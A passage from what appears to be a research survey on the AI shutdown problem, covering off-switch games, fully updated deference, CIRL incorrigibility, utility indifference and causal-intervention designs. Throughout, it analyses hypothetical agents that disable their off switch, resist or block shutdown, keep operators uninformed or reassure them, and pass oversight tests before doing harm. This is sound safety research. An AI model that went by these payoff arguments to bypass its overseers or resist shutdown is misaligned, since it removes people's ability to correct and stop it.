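For example, let $\mu=2$, and suppose the human misjudges the action's value by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. If $\sigma=4$, the formula gives about $1.18-0.69=0.49$, so the robot defers. If $\sigma=1$ and the human is just as reliable, the formula gives about $0.10-0.53=-0.42$, so the robot acts at once.

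Losing the incentive to defer can be appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In their calculations, extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but reduces how much the robot achieves for the human, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to the robot.

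*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The trade-off between the robot's confidence and the human's errors remains in the general case.

### Listening without deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example adapted from Stuart Russell to show how small a chance of error can make an agent stop deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking it without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always matches her preference. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, Rob books without asking. A mismatch might occur because Rob mishears her answer,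 or because Alice lies or deceives herself about what she wants.

Rob would still lose nothing by hearing her answer. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing the answer and then deciding for himself is worth exactly 40, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring gives Rob information but removes his option to ignore it, so the mathematical result that free information never hurts supports listening to people more than obeying them.

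The statistician I. J. Good proved the result about information only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth points out that designers may want agents that give extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, and an agent that assigns any probability to making a mistake when it updates will refuse free information in some situations.

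Neth's hotel example is the more serious problem in practice, since it requires only a confident agent and a person who occasionally gives a wrong answer. Rob's choice is reasonable if his confidence is reasonable. But people proposed the off-switch game because they didn't trust themselves to write down the right goal, and Neth argues that it is probably just as hard to write down the right prior, which is the agent's distribution over possible human utilities before it sees any evidence. An agent with a strange prior could be confident in an irreversible plan, such as one that stops climate change and permanently turns the sky orange.

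### Fully updated deference

Even with a sensible prior, the agent may no longer have a reason to defer once it has learned enough. The online article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent unsure of its goal would do better to stay on than to let people shut it down, because it can learn everything possible about the goal by observing them and then pursue the goal itself.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two theories. Suppose it considers them equally likely, and values a world full of the right item at 100 and a world full of the wrong one at 0. A half-and-half mixture is then worth 50.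 If people would achieve 60 by the AI's standards after switching it off, it should let them. With a thousand equally likely theories, an equal mixture would be worth only 0.1, so even very incompetent people would do better.

However, if the AI can stay on and find out which theory is right, it can expect nearly 100. This gives it a reason to resist the programmer even before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will be able to learn.

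Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. If there were another, the robot might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide. In the first example, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth $6-0.92=5.08$. If the robot could learn the action's true value by reading the human's old messages, and doing so reduced the payoff by 0.5, disabling the switch and reading them would be worth 5.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists three conditions for deference: suitable uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human and no other source of information about the goal.

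*Problem of fully updated deference* considers several repairs. Designers could make the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. But the AI defers only because it thinks people's choices reflect the goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal from those choices. Designers could instead make people's behaviour ambiguous, so that it fits every remaining theory of the goal. But if people can do well under all of those theories at once, a more capable AI can probably do better under all of them. Finally, the AI might have doubts that no observation could settle, but it would then average over the possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed goal.

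Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell replied that the paperclip AI is certain of something terrible only because somebody gave every reasonable goal a prior probability of zero. He argued that a broad prior would let it converge on what people want. Even if the prior excluded people's exact goal but included one that gave them 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own. He added that staying on to observe is itself an action, so an AI unsure whether people would object to it, perhaps because it was blocking a railway line, should ask about that too.

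Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any rule for learning values that people can now write down to end up far from what they want. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, but if the rule had a mistake, the AI wouldn't let anyone fix the mistake.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the AI's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would fix. If evidence would fix any error, Russell's argument works, and fading deference does little harm. But a shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers made a mistake they didn't notice, such as one in the prior or the learning rule. For that purpose, Yudkowsky's objection seems right.

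### When the reward model has a mistake in it

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the effect a single programming error can have. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, an agent learns a human's reward from the human's behaviour. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows $\theta$ and recommends an action, which the agent treats as evidence about $\theta$.

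There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty agent values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In half of those cases, or 5% of all cases, the true value is −50, which subtracts 2.5 from the human's average. The other 95% of cases can add at most $0.95\times2=1.9$, so the human loses on average, however good the recommendations are.

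Adding the option to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty agent draws the wrong inference from a shutdown order. If $\theta$ is 1, the human orders a shutdown to avoid losing 50, but the agent still expects to gain 54 by continuing. The agent is uncertain about $\theta$ but certain about the sign, which it has wrong.

Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey a shutdown order. The human can now always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent ignores the recommendation. A correct agent earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped at 0, so the average is 0.9. But if a path avoids the place where the order takes effect, the faulty agent takes it, and the human again loses on average.

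A large reward for shutting down makes correct agents shut down as well, so the human gets 0. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would otherwise expect from the moment it reaches the button. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, but the agent avoids the button if doing so slightly increases its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware.

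Testing the agent's model can miss such errors too. In one proposed safeguard, the agent follows human orders for a trial period and keeps following them permanently if its model predicts them badly. Carey imagines an agent that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one when acting on its own. It predicts the orders perfectly, passes the test and then does harm at every step. If the good action is shutting down, the agent ignores shutdown orders after the trial.

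Carey concludes that the shutdown button shouldn't depend on every other part of the system being correct. He recommends a small, simple module that detects shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions, with code short enough for people to verify. Even if its prior or reward function is wrong, the agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't design one. The module is probably easier to build than an objective that gives the agent no reason to avoid it, since the hard-coded agent took another path even though its override worked.

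### When the human and the agent know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that the robot may bypass its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

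| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an overall average of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to $(3-1+0+5)/4=1.75$.

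If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human would run only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant never needs to bypass the human if it can report everything it has observed, or if its observations tell the human nothing new. If the assistant instead knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask.

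Partly improving the human's information or the communication between human and assistant can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Letting the assistant send one more message can similarly turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. Garber and colleagues explain that new information makes new combinations of decisions possible, and the best of these may involve less asking.

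The human gains in each of these cases, as the game scores it. Garber and colleagues argue that people should still worry about them because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. For example, someone might accept a slightly lower payoff to keep the final say. The examples also assume that the human and the assistant have worked out the best joint policy. A human who doesn't take the assistant's policy into account can do worse after learning more, which could give the assistant a reason to keep that human uninformed.

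### Learning from choices, and putting shutdown first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a learning step to the original game. Their robot sees the human's choices between pairs of options, infers a distribution over the human's utility function, and then acts, defers or does nothing. They confirm that deferring to a human who makes mistakes is never the best choice for a robot that is certain what the human wants.

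Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that also estimated their uncertainty, with different degrees of accuracy, made similar decisions to one another. They conclude that even a rough estimate of uncertainty is much better than none.

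They also find that a robot defers less if answering its questions burdens the human. A robot with no uncertainty then stops deferring even to a perfect judge. In the first example, a robot that is 95% sure gains 0.4 by asking a perfect judge, so it acts without asking if the interruption lowers the human's utility by more than 0.4.

Another difficulty is that people who train language models often ask a person to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the two can't be compared. Someone forced to choose between such answers may pick differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this inconsistency makes the person look irrational to the robot, which weakens the robot's incentive to defer. They propose letting people leave such pairs unranked and having the robot learn several utility functions at once.

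For shutdown itself, they supplement uncertainty by making the value of shutting down depend on the human's instruction and giving obedience lexical priority over the task. The robot compares two options by obedience and considers the task only if the options tie, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters are the same. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one. If the robot instead scored obedience and the task separately and added the scores, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh disobedience.

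Lexical priority goes further than Nayebi's weights, which are large but finite. If the robot compares probabilities of obedience, it would abandon its whole task to make disobedience very slightly less likely. If obeying "stay on" ranks equally with obeying "shut down", the task breaks the tie, so a robot that could influence the instruction would have a reason to get the one that suits its task. Lexical priority therefore secures obedience but not necessarily the second and third desiderata.

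### What each approach assumes about the goal

An agent that learns from its off switch has a reason to keep it. In the first example, deferring to a perfect judge is worth 3.2 more than acting, so the robot would give up almost 3.2 to keep its switch working, while an agent with the 2015 correction term would give up nothing. The uncertain agent also has a reason to notice when its operators look worried, which an agent with a fixed weight $q$ ignores.

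These advantages depend on the agent having roughly correct beliefs about the human. Suppose a design error makes the agent certain that an action is worth 10 when its true value is −8, and the agent thinks the human errs 1% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 9.9, so it disables the switch. An agent with the correction term and the same mistaken belief built into $U_N$ gains nothing by preventing a press, and it shuts down when somebody presses the button, without needing to doubt its goal or think that the human is right.

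Indifference therefore assumes much less about the normal goal, but it needs a correct $U_S$ and an agent with no incidental reason to interfere with the button. *The Veto Variable* notes that Thornley's agents, whose preferences are incomplete, don't need to be uncertain about their objective either.

Designers could try to combine the approaches by making $U_N$ an uncertain estimate of what people want. But a button press is informative only because people's judgement causes it, and an agent that plans under $do(\text{no press})$ or $do(\text{press})$ treats the press as independent of that judgement. Such an agent could still learn about its goal from conversations and ordinary feedback. It would not value the button as a source of advice, but it would also have no reason to remove it once it thought it had nothing left to learn.

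## What happens when the agent's world model is wrong

Every objective in this family depends on the agent's predictions about two cases, one where the shutdown button is pressed and one where it isn't, and only one of them can happen. Some errors in these predictions only make the agent worse at its task, but others restore its incentive to prevent or cause a press.

### False beliefs that leave indifference intact

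In their paper on indifference methods, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. They warn briefly that if the agent's model differs from the true one, designers must compute every correction using the agent's model. The agent decides whether to interfere with its button by comparing what it expects in each case, so the correction has to match those expectations, even though this puts a known mistake into the agent's reward.

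Suppose the agent expects a utility of 130 from normal operation, although the true figure is 100, and $U_S$ gives 30 for a safe shutdown. With the 2015 correction term, the agent receives $30+(130-30)=130$ if the shutdown button is pressed. It also expects 130 if the button is not pressed, so it gains nothing by interfering with the button.

An error in the world model still affects the agent's work. Suppose the agent values a cheap concrete at 130 and a better one at 110, but the cheap concrete will crack and is really worth −50. The agent pours the cheap concrete. When the operators see cracks and press the shutdown button, the agent stops, having done nothing to prevent the press.

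False beliefs can also make the shutdown itself harmful. An agent might wrongly believe that a crane lowers its load gently when the power goes off. When somebody presses the button, the agent cuts the power and the load falls. The agent obeyed, so better incentives would not have helped. More experience may not help either. Carey notes that an agent with an incorrect prior or reward function does not converge on the truth.

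### When the correction comes from another estimate

Designers might want to calculate the correction from a better source than the agent's own beliefs, such as a separate neural network or an overseer's judgement. Let $\hat V_N$ be the source's estimate of $U_N$ without a press and $\hat V_S$ its estimate of $U_S$ after one. Let $V_N$ and $V_S$ be what the agent itself believes. Without a press, the agent expects $V_N$. After a press, it expects $V_S+\hat V_N-\hat V_S$. Its gain from a press is the difference:

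$$(\hat V_N-V_N)-(\hat V_S-V_S).$$

If $U_N$ is 100 according to the source and 130 according to the agent, and they agree about $U_S$, the gain is −30. Reducing the chance of a press by 0.2 is then worth $0.2\times30=6$ to the agent, so it will give up anything less than 6 to do so. The table shows other combinations for an agent that believes $U_N$ is 130 and $U_S$ is 30.

| Outside estimate of $U_N$ | Outside estimate of $U_S$ | Agent's gain from a press | It has a reason to |
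|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 30 | 0 | leave the button alone |
| 100 | 30 | −30 | prevent a press |
| 160 | 30 | 30 | cause a press |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | leave the button alone |
| 117 | 27 | −10 | prevent a press |

In the fourth row, the source is 30 too low on both values, so the errors cancel. In the last row, it is 10% too low on both, and the errors don't cancel because the values differ.

The agent resists even if normal operation is worth 100, in which case the source in the second row is accurate and the agent is mistaken. Designers who discover such a mistake should therefore correct the agent's beliefs and compute the correction term from them. A fixed payoff for shutdown is an extreme case of the same problem, because the designers' estimate stays the same even if the agent wins the lottery and expects more from continuing to operate.

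Delay can also open a gap between the agent's beliefs and the value estimates used for corrections. If the designers save a copy of the agent's value estimates every night and use it for the next day's corrections, an agent that learns good news at noon has a reason to avoid a press until midnight. Hudson recommends that the part of the network that predicts values and the part that chooses actions share everything except their final layers. Both parts then work from the same information, so it is reasonable to treat the predictions as the agent's beliefs.

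### Holding the wrong thing fixed

An agent with a do-weighted objective doesn't receive a correction, so it avoids the mismatch. But it needs a causal model, and the designers must intervene on the right variable in it. In a button press, an operator decides to stop the agent, reaches the button and pushes it, and the button sends a signal down a wire to a controller, which starts the shutdown. The intervention sets one event in this chain from outside, and the agent no longer has a reason to care about the events before it.

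| What the intervention sets | What the agent has a reason to maintain | What it can neglect |
|---|---|---|
| The signal at the controller | The shutdown procedure | The wire, the button and people's access to it |
| The button | The wire and the shutdown procedure | People's access to the button |
| A human's attempt to press | Access, button, wire and procedure | Whether people know enough to want a press |

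Suppose each case has a weight of one half, removing the wire adds 0.01 to $U_N$, and $U_S$ is 30 if the machinery stops and −1000 if it doesn't. If the designers intervene on the button, removing the wire loses $0.5\times1030=515$ and gains 0.005, so the agent keeps the wire. If they intervene on the signal, the signal arrives in the agent's calculation even without a wire, so the agent removes the wire to gain 0.005. Nobody can then stop the agent, even though it isn't trying to avoid shutdown.

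A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* described the same failure in an agent that copies itself. If both subagents treat the signal as certain to arrive, they may build copies without the part that transmits it. The reply was that the subagents should treat the button, rather than the signal, as fixed. Both would then want the signal to be accurate.

Intervening earlier in the chain protects more of it, but never all of it. Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference, which intervenes on the human's instruction, gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly, and an operator who doesn't know about the cracks has no reason to press the button.

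### When the meaning of "pressed" changes

A variable that represents the button correctly at first may later stop doing so. Wentworth and Lorell list several related questions that their proposal leaves open. The agent's notion of a pressed button has to match the operators' notion, the subagents have to agree on it, and both conditions have to keep holding as the subagents learn more about the world.

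For example, an agent might learn in training that "pressed" means that a plastic cap is down. Later the operators add a software command that sends the same shutdown signal without moving the cap. The intervention that the agent uses to compute counterfactual outcomes holds the cap up but does not affect the command, so the agent treats the command like any other accident that could interrupt its work. If normal operation is worth 100 and there is a 10% chance that someone will use the command, blocking it is worth $0.1\times100=10$. The agent therefore has a motive to resist shutdown, even though its objective is unchanged and it still leaves the cap alone.

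The subagents' bet is also disrupted if they have different concepts of what counts as pressing the button. Suppose the working subagent watches the cap and the shutdown subagent watches the signal. When the operators use the software command, the cap stays up but the signal arrives, so both subagents think they have won control. If the cap goes down but the signal fails, both think they have lost. Their contract doesn't cover either situation.

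The agent's concept of a button press could change even without new equipment. An agent that studies its own hardware may come to think of the press as a change in voltage, or as a decision in an operator's brain. These normally occur together, so a switch from one concept to the other would be hard to notice during ordinary use.

### Conditioning on an event the agent has ruled out

The 2015 bonus is an average over the cases without a press, so it is undefined if an action makes a press certain. If the action makes a press almost certain, the bonus depends on a few strange cases, where the agent's model is least reliable.

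Suppose the agent wrongly believes that there is a one-in-a-million chance that a secret patron will block the button and give it resources worth a million. Ordinary operation is worth 100, and the chance of a press is one half. If the agent leaves the button alone, the patron raises its bonus only from 100 to about 102. But it could build a device that presses the button unless the patron blocks it or the device breaks, which also has a one-in-a-million chance. The patron now accounts for half of the unpressed cases, and the bonus is

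$$\frac{10^{-6}\times100+10^{-6}\times10^{6}}{2\times10^{-6}}\approx500{,}000.$$

The agent builds the device because of a belief too weak to affect its ordinary plans, and finding out that the belief is false would take millions of runs.

The causal counterfactual has a related weakness: it fails if the agent rules out both rare events. At the concert, those events are human checks on guests with and without a valid ID. If the robot becomes convinced that nobody will check a particular guest, the reward for handling that guest's drinks disappears, and it has no reason to give the wristband correctly. This happens whether or not the robot is right.

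An intervention avoids the undefined average, since the agent can evaluate $do(\text{no press})$ even when a press is certain. But the agent still has to fill in the details of the imagined world where the button is up. If it has welded the button down, that world could be one where the weld broke or one where an operator cut it. These worlds may have very different values, and the agent has never observed either.

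### Training an agent to think it has no influence

An agent that doesn't know its conduct affects the operators has no reason to manipulate them, although it may still do so by accident. *Stop button* proposes to create this attitude through training. Its objective is

$$E[B\mid do(\text{attempt})]+E[U_N\mid do(\text{no attempt})],$$

where an attempt means that a human tries to press the button, and $B$ is 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, perhaps within a minute.

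The first term gives the AI a reason to keep the button within reach. If people liked the AI so much that they planned to destroy the button, it would explain why they should keep it. But it would also monitor people for any wish to press the button and press it for them, in case they tripped on the way. It would keep people alive because the dead can't try to press the button, even if their lives were worse than death. It has no reason to connect its other machines to the button. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI shuts down on request while its drones keep running and kill everyone, yet both terms stay high. The designers must also decide whose attempts to press the button count, because the second term, taken literally, describes a world in which no human at all wants to stop the AI.

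The training would use a world model with one part that predicts physics and another that predicts people. In some simulated runs, the designers replace the second part with a model of people who try to press the button whatever the AI does, and in others with a model of people who never try. The AI practises shutting down in the first kind of run and pursuing $U_N$ in the second. Some runs start with people who have no wish to press and change them partway through, so that the AI can't tell at once which kind of run it is in. The simulated attempts have to cover the ways people really behave, or the AI may learn to allow only one unnatural way of pressing.

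A critic in the comments doubted that the lesson would last beyond training. In training, ordinary physics would explain everything the AI saw except people's wish to shut it down, so a capable AI would suspect that something was controlling the people. Once deployed, it would find that their wishes now depended on what it did, conclude that it was no longer in training, and perhaps stop behaving as it had there. For example, it might see people running for the shutdown button, infer that they wanted to press it for ordinary reasons, and lock the doors.

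The post's author replied that the AI would have seen such cases. The change in people can come at any point in a run, including just after the AI has built itself a fortress, and the AI would learn to let them in. Every run would also contradict the idea that the AI's conduct affects people's wishes, and a neural network has ample capacity to learn an exception to a general rule. An AI that shuts down soon after the first attempt also has little time to collect evidence against the exception. The author later admitted underestimating the objection, particularly for a network that keeps learning while in use.

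The point about time is weak because it covers only what happens after an attempt, and the AI might work for months before one, among people who frown, ask questions or step towards the button. Suppose training leaves the AI believing, at odds of a million to one, that it has no influence on them. If people move towards the button after 80% of its alarming actions, and it would expect this after only 20% if it had no influence, each such reaction multiplies the odds that it has influence by four. Since $4^{10}$ is about a million, ten reactions in a row bring the odds to roughly even. A network that can't learn while in use would avoid this problem, but it would also be much less useful.

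The critic expected that once the AI believed it could affect people's wishes, the incentive to manipulate them would return in proportion to the difference between the two terms. Since $B$ is never more than 1, the AI would then in effect have a fixed payoff for shutdown, with the usual reasons to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button.

The critic nevertheless thought the proposal contained a good idea, and compared it with a simpler design, in which the AI's goal depends on a hidden fact that it treats as unrelated to anything it does. When somebody presses the button, the AI acts as if the fact were true, although it doesn't treat the press as evidence that it is. This design requires fewer false beliefs but gives the AI less reason to keep the button. The AI in *Stop button* values the button as a source of information, but only as long as it believes it can't influence the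 people who press it.

A designer can avoid the false belief by building the intervention into the way the agent plans. The agent can then know that people react to it but score each plan as if they didn't, so nothing it learns about them restores the incentive. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* asked how the subagents could keep functioning in worlds that they regard as contradictory. Wentworth similarly replied that the intervention is part of the planning machinery, not the agent's beliefs, but considered this only part of the answer. This approach is harder to build than a simulator with different people in it, because someone has to find the operators' decision inside the agent's model.

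### Why experience does not correct the error

A planner that uses interventions still has to predict what would happen in the hypothetical case. Armstrong and Gorman show in *Counterfactual control incentives* how this prediction can fail, using the example of an AI that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game. A new player who loses to an opponent with an expensive weapon may overrate the weapon and buy it. To remove the AI's incentive to arrange such losses, the designers tell it to predict what the player would buy if the match had not changed the player's opinion of the weapons.

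This works if the match changes nothing else that matters. Suppose the choice is between a longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. The AI predicts that a player with unchanged opinions would buy the longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by promoting the flashy one.

Now replace the flashy sword with an equally expensive mace. Losing to a mace raises the player's opinion of maces and also teaches the player how to use one. The AI has to predict what a player would buy with the new skills but the old opinions, and no such player exists. Say the longsword sells for 5 and the mace for 20. Two models fit everything the AI has seen:

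| | After facing a longsword | After facing a mace | New skills, old opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI observes | 5 | 20 | Never happens |
| Model 1: opinions decide purchases | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Model 2: skills decide purchases | 5 | 20 | 20 |

With the first model, the AI has no reason to promote the mace, while with the second it behaves as though the designers had changed nothing. More data of the same kind can't settle which model is right. A few unusual players might supply the missing combination, but they could also mislead the AI. Gorman and Armstrong imagine an artist who doesn't notice how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then choose opponents for everybody based on this one person.

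The same problem can affect a shutdown button. Suppose an agent can explain its work in a way that both reassures the operators and teaches them to use its results. The designers cut the causal path that runs through reassurance because they don't want the agent to talk people out of pressing the button. The agent must then predict how the work would go with operators who have learned from the explanation but are as worried as before. If it has only seen the two effects together, it may credit all the benefit to the teaching, including the part that came from reassured operators interrupting less. It would then still have a reason to reassure people, even though its diagram shows no influence through reassurance.

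Shutdowns also distort the agent's data directly. Suppose the agent can choose between the first section's project, which is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 and which the operators stop if it goes badly, and a steady alternative worth 60. The agent's records of risky projects that ran to the end include only successes. If it uses them to estimate $do(\text{no press})$, it gets 100 instead of 50 and chooses the risky project. Its objective specifies an intervention, but an estimate from these records conditions on the button not being pressed, so the agent unintentionally manages the news.

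### Getting evidence about the missing case

Randomisation breaks the link between presses and the reasons for them. If a lottery disconnects the button in 1% of runs, those runs are a fair sample of what happens without a press. In the example, 10,000 risky projects would include about 100 such runs. Their average would have a standard error of 5, just small enough to distinguish 50 from 60. But in about half of those runs, the operators would be unable to stop a failing project. That might be acceptable for a warehouse robot, but it is not for an agent that could do irreversible harm.

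Random presses are much safer than random disconnections because they work like fire drills. They can show whether the cranes stop and whether the agent has kept its shutdown procedure working. They also help test full obedience as Carey and Everitt define it, since that covers requests nobody would ordinarily have made. However, a drill is good evidence only if the agent can't tell it from a real request.

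In Hudson's first gridworld, a very simple setting, the designated tile requested shutdown at random, so the runs without a request were a fair sample of what happens without one. The agents also saw what refusal leads to in 512 practice runs of refusing shutdown. But with real operators, the runs without a request would mostly be the ones where the agent had behaved well. Hudson also suggests randomizing whether an agent's acceptance takes effect, so that the agent keeps seeing what refusal leads to, but the experiments did not use this method.

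Hudson's design relies heavily on the agent accurately predicting the value of refusing shutdown. In the earlier example, the direct path was worth 24 if the agent refused shutdown, and pushing the button first was worth 20. If the agent's estimate for refusing on the direct path drifts below 20, it goes back to disabling the tile. The agent might not notice the drift if it stopped refusing long ago.

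Gorman and Armstrong propose avoiding imagined combinations by using a random future event, as Armstrong did with the detonator that sometimes fails. Such an event is independent of everything the agent currently knows or does, so the agent can change it in its calculations without changing anything else. They are less sure that the policy counterfactual has this independence. Another advantage of the detonator is that it sometimes does fail, which provides data about that case, but a failure rate of one in a million would produce very little.

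A simulator can produce any combination the designers like, including skilled players with old opinions or operators who never get worried. *Stop button* depends on this ability, but describes the method without testing it. The simulator's predictions about people also come from data. If that data can't distinguish reassurance from understanding, the simulated people will reflect whichever guess the designers or the network made.

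Designers could also use cautious estimates where data are scarce. Hudson leaves incentives for conservative action, meant mainly to limit side effects, to future work. Caution about the value estimates themselves could backfire. If an overseer supplies a cautious 100 for the correction term while the agent still plans with its best guess of 130, the agent again has a reason to prevent a press. To avoid this, the agent would have to plan with the cautious figure too. Even then, caution penalises whichever option the agent has seen least. If Hudson's agent has seen fewer refusals than detours and takes 5 off its estimate for the direct path, that path falls from 24 to 19, and the agent pushes the button instead because doing so is worth 20.
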